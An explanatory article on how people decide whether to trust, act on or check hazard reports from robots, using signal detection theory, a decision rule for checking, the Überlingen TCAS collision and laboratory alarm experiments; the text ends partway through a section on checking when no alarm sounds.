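# Human trust and verification of hazard reports from robots and other embodied AI agents

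## What is a hazard report from a robot, and what counts as verifying it?

A hazard report is a statement or signal from an agent that a danger is present. Smoke detectors and cockpit warning lights have given simple ones for decades, and much of what researchers know about how people respond comes from these devices. Robots now give hazard reports too, and they can go and look for a danger and describe it in words. The person who hears the description has to decide what to do, often while busy with something else and unable to see the danger.

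Suppose a woman is working on a puzzle at home when a mobile robot drives in from the kitchen and tells her that the oven is on. She can switch it off, carry on with the puzzle, or look at the oven before deciding. Researchers call these responses complying, ignoring and checking. The case follows an experiment in a test house, described in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, 2019).

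### Four outcomes, and how far to believe a report

The oven is either on or off, and the robot either reports that it is on or stays silent. Each combination has a name in signal detection theory, the standard way to describe detectors that make mistakes. A report is a hit if the oven is on and a false alarm if it is off. Silence is a miss if the oven is on and correct if it is off (usually called a "correct rejection").

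How far she should believe the robot depends on more than how good the robot is. It also depends on the base rate, which is how often the oven is on before anyone considers a report. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the share of switched-on ovens that the robot reports, and *F* for the share of switched-off ovens that it reports by mistake. Bayes' theorem then gives two quantities:

Positive predictive value (PPV) = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

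Negative predictive value (NPV) = (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) + *b*(1 − *H*))

PPV is the share of hazard reports that are true. NPV is the share of silent periods with no hazard. For example, suppose a robot reports 95% of switched-on ovens and wrongly reports 5% of switched-off ones. We can then compare its PPV and NPV in a household that leaves the oven on one evening in fifty and in one that does so one evening in five.

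| Over 1,000 evenings | Oven on 1 evening in 50 | Oven on 1 evening in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 19 | 190 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 49 | 40 |
| Correct silences | 931 | 760 |
| PPV | 28% | 83% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 98.7% |

The robot is the same in both columns, but most of its reports are false in the careful household and most are true in the careless one.

This matters for interpreting the experiments, because laboratories tend to make hazards common. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested several warning systems on a task in which half of all pictures contained a target. One system had a PPV of 90%, but a detector with the same hit and false alarm rates would have a PPV of about 16% in the careful household.

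A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the difference between PPV and NPV. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave students two automated aids that were each right on 60% of trials. One produced 40 hits, 32 false alarms and 8 correct silences, so its PPV was 56% and its NPV 100%. The other produced 8 hits, 32 misses and 40 correct silences, so its PPV was 100% and its NPV 56%. A user should therefore doubt the first aid's alerts and the second aid's silence.

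### Complying, relying and checking

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) uses that contrast to distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting on a hazard report as if it were true, while reliance means treating the agent's silence as a sign that there is no hazard. The woman complies if she switches the oven off because the robot told her to. She relies on the robot if, on another evening, she goes to bed without checking the kitchen because it has told her nothing.

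In principle, compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV, because PPV applies when the alarm sounds and NPV when it is silent. People do not quite behave that way. Wiczorek and colleagues showed 60 students blurred grids of digits and asked whether each contained a 3, with a red or green cue beforehand to signal "threat" or "no threat". They measured how far each cue shifted a student's readiness to declare a threat, compared with blocks that had no cues. Compliance with the red cue was much the same whether NPV was 75% or 95%. But students gave the green cue weight only when PPV was 95%, and none when it was 75%, even though the green cue was right 90% of the time in both groups. Dixon and colleagues found a similar effect in students who steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Those whose aid gave many false alarms steered worse than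 those with a perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent. This was presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, which was unnecessary because the aid never missed a failure. The groups were small (fifteen students per condition in one experiment, eight in the other), but the two results are consistent.

Verifying, or checking, a report means seeking evidence other than the report itself before deciding how to respond. The project page for the oven experiment, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assuring safety and social credibility*, describes it as users cross-checking the robot's assessment against their own experience. Counting how often people act on alarms does not show whether they checked them. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alerts and 35% of its false ones. The alert sounded the same in both cases,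 so the students can only have told true alerts from false ones by reading the gauge.

When a robot reports that an oven has been left on, complying with the report can be hard to distinguish from checking it. The switch is on the oven, so a woman who intends to comply and a woman who intends to check both walk to the kitchen. They differ in what they would do if they found the oven cold. If they could switch the oven off from their phones, an observer could tell them apart, because only the woman who intended to check would need to go to the kitchen.

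A check does little to verify a report unless it could give a different result if the report were wrong. If she asks the robot "are you sure?" and it repeats itself, she learns nothing new about the oven. If she opens a phone app that uses the same sensor as the robot, a faulty sensor will make both wrong. Looking at the oven after switching it off may teach her something about the robot, but it comes too late to verify that report.

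### Why a high trust rating does not show that nobody checked

Many robot studies measure trust, usually by questionnaire, rather than compliance or checking. Most of them cite Lee and See's 2004 definition, from their work on trust in automation, of trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, stress the word "attitude". They say that self-report can capture the attitude but only observing what people do captures trusting behaviour, and they complain that researchers often conflate the two.

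*Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes a scale on which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and another on which they report whether the way it moved made them uneasy. Both questions are retrospective, and neither records whether anyone checked what the robot said. A high reliability score could even result from checking. Someone who has checked ten of a robot's reports that the oven was on, and found it on each time, has excellent grounds for calling the robot reliable. She may still check the eleventh report, because a fire would be terrible and the kitchen is close. Someone who thinks little of the robot may never check, either because she ignores its reports or because switching the oven off is so little trouble that she does it regardless.

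Measurements support the distinction between trusting an automated system and depending on it, though not uniformly. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both. The average correlation across people was quite low, and making the automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites conflicting results. One study found a strong relationship, while another, in which people answered questions with a chatbot's help, found such a large gap between stated trust and behaviour that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

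Driving research comes closer to measuring checking, because eye movements show when a driver is monitoring the road, but its evidence is also mixed. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested 40 people in a simulator with an automated car. Under high risk, trust fell and monitoring rose, as one would expect if lower trust leads people to monitor more. But after the car swerved badly and recovered, monitoring dropped back at once while trust took longer to return. A trust rating is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone checked, though it is decent evidence of an attitude.

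### Overtrust, complacency and automation bias

Writers on automation use these three terms loosely, sometimes for the same thing. The distinction matters because each term names a problem with a different remedy.

In a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard define overtrust as misunderstanding the risk of an action because a person underestimates the chance that the robot will err, the loss if it does, or both. The woman overtrusts the robot if she thinks one report in a thousand is false when the true figure is one in four.

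Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A person can be complacent without holding any false belief. She may know that the robot misses things and still stop glancing at the oven before bed, out of tiredness or habit. One unchecked report doesn't amount to complacency, since some reports are not worth checking. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires a standard for how often she ought to check.

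Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of evidence that people already have or could easily get, even when that evidence contradicts the advice. For example, a person shows automation bias if she cuts the power to the kitchen because a robot reported that the oven was on, even though she can see from her chair that the oven's dial points to "off".

The literature does not always distinguish automation bias, overtrust and complacency. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes automation bias as thinking technology more capable than it is, which makes it hard to distinguish from overtrust. The paper does separate overtrust from complacency. Overtrust is more active, since the person assumes a capability that the system lacks, whereas complacency is a lapse of vigilance. The three often occur together. A person who overtrusts a robot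 has less reason to check it, and if she stops checking, she will rarely find out that her belief is wrong.

### How a robot differs from a smoke detector

An embodied agent is an AI system with a physical body, or with a visible virtual body located in the user's surroundings. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition, which includes physical robots and avatars in virtual or augmented reality but excludes text chatbots. An avatar that appears through a headset to stand beside the oven and point at it therefore qualifies, unlike a message on a phone.

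*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It arranges embodied systems in layers, starting with devices that only sense, such as a door lock that recognises faces. The next layers are dialogue (a museum guide robot), planning and navigation, physical action by arms and humanoids, and finally lasting memory and the use of software tools. A smoke detector would sit at or just below the bottom layer. Most of what makes a robot's report harder to judge than a smoke detector's appears in the higher layers.

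A smoke detector stays on one ceiling, and its silence means that the smoke there has not passed a threshold. A robot moves and chooses where to look, so its silence about an oven may mean that the oven is off or that the robot has not been in the kitchen since lunch. Its negative predictive value (NPV) depends on its route as much as on its sensors, and the user may not know the route. Movement also puts time between the observation and the report. If someone else switches the oven off while the robot is driving to the living room to report it, the user will find the oven off and may conclude that a true report was false.

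A robot that speaks can convey much more than a beep can, such as which appliance is hot, how hot it is, how certain the robot is, and what to do. She can check each of these details, but any of them can be wrong. Because the robot is in the room with her, she can also see that it has just come from the kitchen, or that its camera is pointing somewhere else. Its presence also makes it harder to ignore than a light on a wall.

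The robot may also sense things she cannot, by reading a gas sensor, a thermal camera or the state of a socket in another room. She can see whether an oven dial is turned, but looking tells her very little about a colourless gas, so "I looked and saw nothing" is poor evidence against the report. The test-house experiment included a hazard of roughly this kind, a second robot said to be overheating. Menon explains in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* that the researchers set up its display so that participants could hardly verify the claim.

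### Robots that report hazards today

In homes, hazard reporting is still largely limited to research prototypes and assistive robots, whose planned duties include warning of a forgotten oven or an overdue dose of medicine. Elsewhere it is closer to routine. Operators send wheeled and legged robots round industrial plants with thermal cameras and gas sensors, security firms run patrol robots, and police and soldiers send small robots into buildings ahead of people. These robots often report to someone at a screen, far from the hazard. That person has to check the report with a second sensor, another camera angle or a colleague on site, and the robot may be there to keep people from walking over to look.

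Researchers are also trying to widen the range of hazards that a robot can recognise. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, a University of Michigan and NASA project, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) split the job into identifying hazards, assessing the risk, reducing it and reporting on safety. They tested robots with different bodies in a household and in a lunar habitat. Some of the robots' knowledge of what could go wrong came from ChatGPT, which a simpler program prompted to propose new situations and actions. ChatGPT made plenty of suggestions but often had difficulty turning them into usable changes, so one of the researchers narrowed each round to between two and five. A language model can therefore shape a hazard report before the robot makes it, by influencing what the robot treats as a hazard.

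A language model can also choose the words of the report. In the 2019 test-house experiment, each hazard had a fixed alert. When the same condition always triggers the same sentence, a household can learn over the weeks how often that sentence is true. A language model can phrase the same sensor reading differently every evening, merge it with other observations, or add a cause and a degree of confidence. "The oven is on" might become "You seem to have left the oven on after dinner, and there's a cloth near it." The sensor may support the first half of that sentence, with no evidence for the second. An error can therefore come from the sensing or the wording, and the woman cannot tell from her chair which of them produced a false statement.

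We mostly don't know how people handle reports like that. Wang and colleagues found 86 studies that put a language model into a robot or avatar and tested it with users, and they describe the research as largely exploratory. The open problems they list include whether the model's understanding is reliable, how to keep users' trust at an appropriate level, and how to tie the model's output to what the sensors detect in a changing environment.

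One practical gain is that she can ask a robot with a language model "how do you know?" The answer may help her if it names the sensor and the time of the reading, but it may also be a fluent elaboration of the original claim without any new observation. Her question leads to verification only if the robot goes back to the kitchen or shows her something she can judge for herself.

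## When is it worth checking a report before acting?

Checking takes time and effort, even if only a walk to the kitchen, so nobody should check every report. According to decision theory, a person should estimate how much she can expect to lose by acting at once, by ignoring the report and by checking it first, then pick the option with the smallest expected loss.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that people do something like this in two stages. Operators respond without checking if an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) seems high enough, ignore the alarm if the PPV seems low enough, and check only if it seems to fall in between. The two thresholds depend on what is at stake and can be derived with simple algebra.

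### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the report is true. If she knows nothing specific to this report, *p* is the PPV. Let *L* be the loss from ignoring a real hazard, *F* the loss from a needless response, and *c* the loss from making a check. (*F* was the false-alarm rate in the earlier formulas, but from here on it is a loss.) Assume for now that the check is instant and never wrong. The right response, made at once, has zero loss.

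| Response | Loss if the hazard is real | Loss if there is no hazard | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | *F* | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Ignore | *L* | 0 | *pL* |
| Check first | *c* | *c* | *c* |

Checking beats ignoring when *c* is less than *pL*, which means that *p* is above *c*/*L*. It beats acting at once when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *c*/*F*. So checking is the best choice when

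*c*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*F*

This range can be empty. The lower limit is below the upper one only if *c*/*L* + *c*/*F* is less than 1, or equivalently if

*c* < *LF*/(*L* + *F*)

To see what that last quantity means, suppose she cannot check. She should act if *p* is above *F*/(*L* + *F*) and ignore the report if it is below. At that probability, acting and ignoring both have an expected loss of *LF*/(*L* + *F*), and at any other probability the better choice has a smaller expected loss. So even a perfect check cannot reduce her expected loss by more than *LF*/(*L* + *F*), and she should never check if checking would lose her more than that. This amount is always smaller than *F*, so a check that would lose her more than a needless response is never worth making, however bad the hazard.

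It also follows from the algebra that a check is worth most when *p* equals *F*/(*L* + *F*). If a missed hazard is fifty times as bad as a needless response, that is about 2%. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when PPV was 50%, because people are most uncertain there, but a check is worth most at 50% only if the two errors are equally bad.

### The oven example in numbers

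The following values are illustrative. The woman at her puzzle can cut power to the whole kitchen from her phone. If the report is false, this stops the dishwasher and freezer needlessly, so let *F* be 20. Let *L* be 1,000, averaged over the many evenings when a forgotten oven burns nothing and the rare one when it starts a fire. Walking to the kitchen to check counts as 2 on the same scale. She lives in the careful household, where the robot's 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate give a PPV of about 28%.

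Her expected loss is 0.72 × 20, or 14.4, if she cuts the power at once, and 279 if she ignores the report. The loss from checking is 2, so she should get up and look, even though the report is probably false.

Checking is the better choice for her whenever the probability that the report is true is between 0.2% (*c*/*L*) and 90% (1 − *c*/*F*). The careless household's PPV of 83% is within that range, but there the walk saves her only about 1.5. She would do better to cut the power without looking only if the oven were on more than about one evening in three.

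The result depends heavily on how much is lost by responding to a false report, and reducing that loss can remove the need to check. Suppose her phone could switch off the oven alone. Switching off a cold oven does almost no harm, so *F* might be 1. That is less than the 2 she would lose by walking over to check, so she should tap the button every time without checking.

### Checks that take time or put the checker in danger

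Real checks take time, and a hazard can get worse in the meantime. Let *D* be the extra loss that the delay causes when the hazard is real. The expected loss from checking is then *c* + *pD*, so checking is better than acting at once only if *p* is below (*F* − *c*)/(*F* + *D*).

If *D* is 50 in the oven example, the expected loss from checking is 2 + 0.28 × 50, or about 16, against 14.4 for cutting the power at once, so acting is now better. The upper limit of the checking range falls from 90% to 26%, just under the PPV. The delay adds only a twentieth of the loss from ignoring a real hazard, but that is enough to make checking the worse choice because a needless response causes little loss.

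Danger to the person who checks has the same effect, since checking can injure her only if the hazard is real. Someone who enters a room to check for gas, or opens a door to check for an intruder, exposes herself to the hazard, so *D* then includes her own injury.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a simulated mission with this problem. A person searches a series of sites for threats, and at each one a robot recommends whether to deploy a second, armoured robot for protection. Going in without the armoured robot is faster and reveals whether there was a threat, but the person may be hurt. She has no safe way to check, so she must either comply or take the risk. A drone scans each site beforehand to update the robot's estimate of the threat. If she could examine the drone's pictures herself, she could check the report with almost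 no *D*, which could be worthwhile even when going in unprotected is not.

### When the robot stays silent

The same comparison applies when the robot has reported nothing. Here *p* is the probability that the oven is on despite the lack of a report, which is 1 minus the negative predictive value (NPV). The check is a patrol, in which she walks to the kitchen before bed without any prompting.

With the 95% hit rate, the oven is on in about one in a thousand evenings when the robot reports nothing. Going to bed without looking has an expected loss of 1.07, less than the loss of 2 from doing the patrol, so she can rely on the robot. If the hit rate is 80%, the expected loss from not looking is 4.3 and she should do the patrol. The break-even hit rate is about 91%.

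The lower hit rate reduces the share of reports that are true (the PPV) only from 28% to 25%, so she should check them as before. But the nightly patrol is unnecessary only with the robot that has the higher hit rate. A household that judged the robots just by how often their reports were true would barely notice this difference.

These figures apply only if the robot has inspected the oven. If it has not, the risk stays at the base rate of 2%, and the expected loss from going to bed is 20, ten times the loss from the walk.

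### How much her own observation can tell her

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that she never mistakes a cold oven for a hot one but sometimes overlooks a real hazard. Let *s* be the share of real hazards that she would notice. If she looks and sees nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the remaining probability of a hazard:

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

If she would notice 95% of such hazards, seeing nothing lowers the probability from 28% to about 2%. If she would notice only 30%, as might happen with a faint gas leak, seeing nothing lowers it only to about 21%, so she should be nearly as worried after a careful check as she was before.

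Under the stakes in the example, she should respond to a 21% chance of a hazard, because ignoring it has an expected loss of over 200 and responding has one of about 16. Since she should respond whether or not she sees anything, looking first cannot change her decision and wastes time. A handheld gas meter could change her decision, because it would raise *s*.

With the original numbers and *s* at 95%, looking first and acting on what she sees gives a loss of 2 for the walk and about 14 for the hazards she overlooks. The total of about 16 is more than she would lose by cutting the power without looking. She would have to notice about 96% of the hazards before looking became worthwhile. Nearly everyone can do that when checking an oven dial, but probably not when checking for overheated wiring behind a wall. When missing a hazard is much worse than responding needlessly, a check has to be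 almost infallible to justify overruling the report.

A check can also repeat the robot's error. If she opens the robot's camera feed on her phone, the same reflection on the oven door can mislead her too. If an independent detector with the same error rates as the robot also indicated that the oven was on, the probability that it was on would rise from 28% to 88%. But if her look at the feed agrees with 95% of the robot's true reports and 80% of its false ones, agreement raises the probability only to about 32%.

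### Warnings that people must obey unchecked

A rule forbids airline pilots to check one kind of warning before acting on it. The warning comes from TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system (regulators use the more general name ACAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the sequence of warnings above 20,000 feet. When the closest approach is 48 seconds away, the crew hear a "traffic" advisory. They look for the other aircraft and prepare, but should not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds they hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", and should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If both aircraft carry the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the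 other hears "descend".

*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the current rule as published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. The only exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

The rule was less clear on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided at night over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft from Bergamo were both at 36,000 feet, on courses crossing at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling both while moving between two workstations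 to deal with a delayed Airbus. His telephone connection to the Airbus's destination had failed, and his screen's visual conflict alert was unavailable during maintenance.

The controller noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. As his message ended, their TCAS issued a "climb" advisory and the Boeing's issued "descend". The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down," and the controller repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot objected again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

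The Tupolev's crew had discussed the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute, and the commander had it in sight 56 seconds before the collision. But they needed to know whether it would pass above or below them, and they could not see that, because at night and at that height they had nothing to judge its distance or altitude against. The navigator thought that the Boeing would pass beneath them. The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second on almost constant bearings, so each appeared as a nearly stationary light until the last few seconds. In the formula above, *s* was close to zero.

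The controller, the other source they might have used to check the advisory, was in a worse position than the computer. He did not know that either crew had received a resolution advisory, and his radar did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was ahead and to the right (two o'clock) when it was on the left (ten o'clock), and the pilot in command apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

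Most of the case for obeying such an advisory without checking it follows from the decision rule. Because seconds matter, *D* is nearly as large as *L*, and a check that uses up the remaining time does as much harm as ignoring the warning. Checking by eye also reveals little. The BFU stated that after a resolution advisory the crew has "no better basis for a decision" than the one TCAS provides. A needless response does little harm, since according to the manuals a typical manoeuvre would change the aircraft's altitude by only 300 to 500 feet.

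The remaining reason is missing from the rule derived above, which assumes that the hazard does not react to what the person does. The other crew is acting on a matching advisory, so a pilot who follows a different source can turn the other aircraft's safe manoeuvre into a fatal one. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Descending was dangerous because the Boeing's crew was also descending, in obedience to its own TCAS advisory.

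According to the FAA, the Tupolev's operator had trained its crews to prioritise air traffic control, while the Boeing's operator had trained its crews to prioritise TCAS. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision, although another paragraph prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. It would therefore be unfair to blame only one pilot's judgement.

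The same conflict had already occurred over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then called for a climb, but the crew kept descending towards a DC-10 that was descending on its own TCAS advisory. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision with abrupt last-second manoeuvres, which seriously injured nine people. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) tightened its procedures after the two accidents. The amended text warns that an aircraft the pilots can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. ICAO also gave stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS. Pilots therefore follow an agreed order of priority instead of obeying every alarm unconditionally or having to work out an order in the cockpit.

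Few robot reports meet these conditions. A report that someone left the oven on meets none of them. A robot's warning to leave a room because its sensor has detected carbon monoxide comes closer, because people cannot see or smell the gas, staying to investigate could kill them, and leaving takes only a few minutes. Even then, people should obey the warning without checking it only if engineers have already tested the detector and established how often it is wrong.

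### What if people don't know the numbers?

It is partly right to object that nobody doing a puzzle at home knows *p*, *L* or *F*, let alone multiplies them, but the objection is stronger for some of these quantities than for others.

People can learn *p* reasonably well if they get feedback. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had 56 participants run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The alarm's PPV was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers, hearing a sound whenever they responded wrongly, and then estimated how often the alarm had been right. Their estimates rose almost in step with the true values, though they were too low at 70% and 90% and too high at 10%. How often participants then acted on alarms was much more closely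 related to these estimates than to their stated trust. Participants could not check the alarms, so the experiment measured only compliance.

However, knowing *p* did not lead participants to apply the rule. The experiment penalised missed faults and needless repairs equally, so they should have repaired every flagged container when PPV was above 50% and none when it was below. They came close to this at 70% and 90%, but at the lower values they repaired roughly the share of containers they believed to be faulty. This habit, called probability matching, leads to avoidable errors. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who repairs a random 30% of the flagged containers makes the right decision 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who repairs none. The answer to the title's question about rational consideration is therefore mixed, because people attended to the right quantity but did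 not use it in the best way.

A household has far fewer reports to learn from. In the careful household, the robot would make about 25 reports a year, of which about seven would be true. With so few reports, the true PPV could easily be 15% or 45%. But in the original example, checking is the best choice anywhere between 0.2% and 90%, so this uncertainty does not matter. The rule is most useful in cases like this, where rough estimates are enough. It helps little when *p* is near a limit, but there the options are nearly equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm.

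*L* and *F* are harder, because people can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken. Bhat and colleagues give each person a weight *w* for avoiding injury and 1 − *w* for saving time. In their simulation, a person who meets a threat unprotected loses 10 units of health, and deploying the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. Deploying the robot is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above (1 − *w*)/*w*. This threshold is 25% for someone with a weight of 0.8 and 67% for someone with a weight of 0.6. If the threat is 50% likely, the first person should deploy the robot and the second should go in without it.

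A robot that recommends an action has to assume such weights, and they may differ from the user's. In the simulations, a mismatch damaged trust only a little when threats were rare and much more when they were common. In a follow-up experiment with human participants, a robot that inferred the weights from people's choices earned higher trust than one that did not adapt, at least when it started with a poor guess. This result is about trust rather than checking, but it suggests a reason for a robot to report the hazard and its probability separately from its advice, since a user may accept the report and still reasonably reject the advice.

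The rule counts only a check's benefit to the current decision, but the user also learns from each check how often the robot is right. A new robot's reports are therefore worth checking more often than the rule implies, particularly if the user would otherwise cut the power by phone and never find out whether the oven was on.

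## How often do people check alarms when they can?

The decision rule sets how often people should check alarms. The most detailed evidence on how often they do comes from four experiments that Manzey and colleagues ran with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant at the Technical University of Berlin. The researchers recorded whether each person acted on an alarm, ignored it or checked it, so the results measure behaviour rather than stated trust.

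### The simulated plant

Participants in the first three experiments did two jobs at once. In one, they worked out how much of a chemical the plant was short of, typed the answer and sent an order. In the other, quality control, about six containers a minute passed an automatic monitor, which showed a green light if it classified the contents as sound and a red light, the alarm, if it classified them as faulty. Participants had five seconds to click "rework" or let the container go.

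The monitor was mediocre, flagging 80% of the faulty containers but also 40% of the sound ones. The researchers used the same monitor for all five groups in each experiment and changed only the base rate of faults, which ranged from 5% to 81% of containers. This produced positive predictive values (PPVs) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The negative predictive value (NPV) fell from 98% in the group with the fewest faults to 41% in the group with the most.

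Participants earned 2 points for a correct decision about a container and 1.5 for a correct order. They lost 2 points for a wrong decision about a container, whether they missed a fault or reworked a sound container. Points counted towards a cash bonus, so participants had a reason to care about both jobs. After practising, they saw a table of the monitor's true record, so they knew its PPV far better than anyone is likely to know a household robot's.

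### What people do when they cannot check

The 56 participants in the first experiment had no way to check alarms. They appear to be the same people whose average responses Wiczorek and Manzey described in 2010. At low PPVs, those averages looked like probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported probability matching in about 90% of their participants, who faced alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

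However, a group average can look like probability matching even if nobody in the group is matching. If three people in ten repaired every flagged container and the other seven repaired none, the group's rate would be 30%. Something close to this happened in Berlin. Of the 35 participants whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 3 acted on nearly all of them, and 16 acted on some and ignored others. Those who mixed their responses acted more often than matching would predict, repairing 20% of flagged containers when 10% were faulty and 66% when half were. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these participants were reluctant to just ignore alarms and settled on a compromise. It isn't clear why Bliss and colleagues found so many more matchers, but seeing the monitor's exact record may have made the Berlin participants more decisive.

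The 16 who ignored nearly everything showed an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which the Berlin paper cites, people responded quickly when PPV was 39% or higher but slowly when it was 25%.

In this experiment, ignoring the alarms was the best strategy whenever most of them were false. It also left more time for orders, and the groups with PPVs of 50% or less sent more of them. Ignoring alarms would be dangerous if a missed hazard were much worse than a needless response. The woman in the careful household, whose robot is right about the oven 28% of the time, should act on every report if she has no way to check.

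### What changes when a check takes eight seconds

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check alarms. They clicked a button, picked the container from a list and, after a two-second delay, saw a coloured image of the heat inside it. The image always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not work on orders.

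The researchers predicted that checking would peak at a PPV of 50%, and the results matched this for the upper half of the range. As PPV rose from 50% to 90%, participants acted on more alarms without checking, and at 90% this was their most common response. Even at 90%, only about 5 of the 16 participants did this for nearly every alarm, while the rest checked many of them.

The prediction failed at low PPVs, where the cry-wolf effect practically vanished even though the monitor was as inaccurate as before. When PPV was 10% or 30%, participants checked almost all alarms, although most turned out to be false. In those two groups, only two of the 32 people ignored more than half the alarms in the second block of trials, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Their checking did not decline over the two blocks of 100 containers, and they ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second block than in the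 first.

Participants with the least reliable alarms made the fewest mistakes, because they rarely relied on an alarm without checking it. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when PPV was 10% and to 95% when it was 30%, but to only 82% when it was 70% and 87% when it was 90%. At a PPV of 90%, participants could have responded correctly to 90% of alarms by reworking every flagged container without checking any.

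An older study gives this result some support. Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996), in *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, gave 100 students information about whether individual alarms were valid while the students did a tracking task. According to a later summary by Wiczorek and Meyer, the students also cross-checked most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them.

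### A longer check and a heavier workload

The third experiment lengthened the check from eight seconds to about 14 by having its 60 participants inspect both temperature and pressure. They checked somewhat less often than participants in the second experiment, but the pattern across the five PPVs was the same. Only three people ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

The fourth experiment, with another 60 people, returned to the original check but added a third job: replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. The extra job affected how people responded to alarms much more than the longer check did, as this table of the most common responses shows.

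| PPV | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and extra job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Check | Check | Act at once |
| 90% | Act at once | Act at once | Act at once |

At a PPV of 10%, three of the 12 busy participants ignored more than 90% of the alarms, so the cry-wolf effect returned even though they could check. At 70%, people who might have checked with a lighter workload mostly followed the alarm without checking. A heavier workload therefore made people check less, and they instead ignored alarms that were probably false and followed those that were probably true.

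The coolant job made each second more valuable, because participants could have spent it earning points elsewhere. Someone weighing up the points would check less for that reason alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that busy people check carelessly. The longer check should have had a similar effect but barely did, so the value of time is probably not the whole explanation. Juggling three jobs may itself discourage people from starting a check, even if a few more seconds of checking does not.

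### How often people check when there is no alarm

Participants could also check containers that had a green light. This is like the woman looking at the oven before bed even though the robot has told her nothing.

In the second experiment, participants were very sensitive to small changes in NPV, the share of green lights that were correct. They checked almost no green lights when the NPV was 98%, but about 40% of them when it was 93%.

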